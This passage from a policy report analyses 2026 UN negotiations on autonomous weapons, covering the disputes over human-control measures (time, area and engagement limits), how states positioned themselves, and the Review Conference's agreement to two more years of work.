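| Limits on time and area | A fixed maximum, perhaps one for each context | No maximum, but shorter and smaller is better | A maximum, and a duty to stay well below it where possible |

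The two-tier approach in the December draft did not quite match the last column, because its first tier depended on lawfulness and effects. It resembles that column, though, and could come to match it. Under the December draft, a weapon with very little human control but highly predictable effects, such as a battery that shoots down rockets over an empty sea, would fall into the second tier. A drafter who believed in a minimum level of human control for its own sake, because a moral agent should make decisions about killing, would have to restore the November 2024 ban to the first tier.

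The table leaves out the choice between "must" and "should" because that choice is independent of all the others. A government can recommend a threshold ("states should not allow a search of more than an hour") or impose a scale ("states must reduce the search as far as feasible"). Türkiye accepted "must" in several paragraphs on the understanding that the word only reflects duties each state already has, and noted that it is not a party to Additional Protocol I. If every state read the text that way, "must" would add no new duties.

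The most practical disagreement was over whether an army needs all the measures or only some. Canada did not regard the measures as cumulative obligations. Israel called them tools for particular circumstances and wanted the list to open with "can include, where appropriate". Bangladesh had already objected that phrases like "can limit" turn essential safeguards into options. Israel's wording is a compensatory rule with no minimum total, so an army could cite a responsible chain of command and omit a time limit, a boundary and an off switch.

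An open list is less of a problem than its critics sometimes imply. If every item on it is compulsory, "inter alia" only means that there may be further conditions, as Article 36 warned in 2013. The list becomes a loophole if the items are also optional, because a state can replace all of them with something of its own. Norway welcomed an introductory phrase from the chair that, it said, makes the measures neither mandatory nor optional, and Pakistan could accept it too. The phrase was a sensible way to reach agreement in a week, but it postpones the question of whether there are any minimum requirements.

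Nobody at the September session asked for a figure in hours or square kilometres. The closest request came from Nigeria, Norway and the ICRC, which wanted to restore a limit on the number of engagements after the chair's proposal dropped it. Norway explained that a weapon would have to stop for a new authorisation after a set number of strikes. With a limit of three, a faulty target profile can cause three wrongful strikes before a person has a chance to notice. In a swarm of fifty munitions with no limit, it can cause fifty. The measure would leave the number to each state, so it sets the same kind of floor as the ICRC's. Its advantage is that an inspector can count strikes, which isn't possible with "adequate anticipation".

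Some states doubt that an international text should make these choices. According to a United Nations transcript, Russia told a preparatory meeting after the session that human control is an important element in complying with IHL but that each state should decide on its forms and methods. Austria warned at the same meeting against a multitude of national approaches and interpretations. Both agree that humans should be in control, but under Russia's approach each state would decide for itself whether programming is enough control.

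### Two more years

Support for a treaty grew during 2026. At the start of the March session, just over 40 states wanted to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, and by the end of that week more than 70 did, according to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF). After the September session, Human Rights Watch counted 76, of which 70 were parties to the convention. Those 70 are about 55% of the 128 parties, enough to win a vote, but the convention works by consensus, so a single party can block a decision.

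The parties held their five-yearly Review Conference from 16 to 20 November 2026. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaigning organisations asked the conference for one year of negotiations on a protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. Early on Saturday 21 November, the conference agreed to two years of work to develop an instrument. The conference president said in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* that some delegations had refused the word "negotiate".

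Accounts differ on who opposed binding rules. Yeni Şafak, relaying the Swiss broadcaster RTS, names the United States and Russia. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report based on The Guardian, describes Russia as leading the opposition and the United States as reluctant but looking for a compromise. It adds that Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye also preferred a non-binding agreement.

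*UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that the group of experts will recommend a legal form for the instrument and that a binding protocol remains possible. UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu called this a "significant achievement". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate and noted that 163 states had supported such a mandate in a General Assembly committee a month earlier.

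The president expected the next two years to clarify "which weapons can be prohibited under international humanitarian law" and which can only be regulated. The experts had recommended their text without prejudice to later discussions, so a delegation may propose the November 2024 ban again. Others may argue, as Russia does, that the weapons need no new restrictions.
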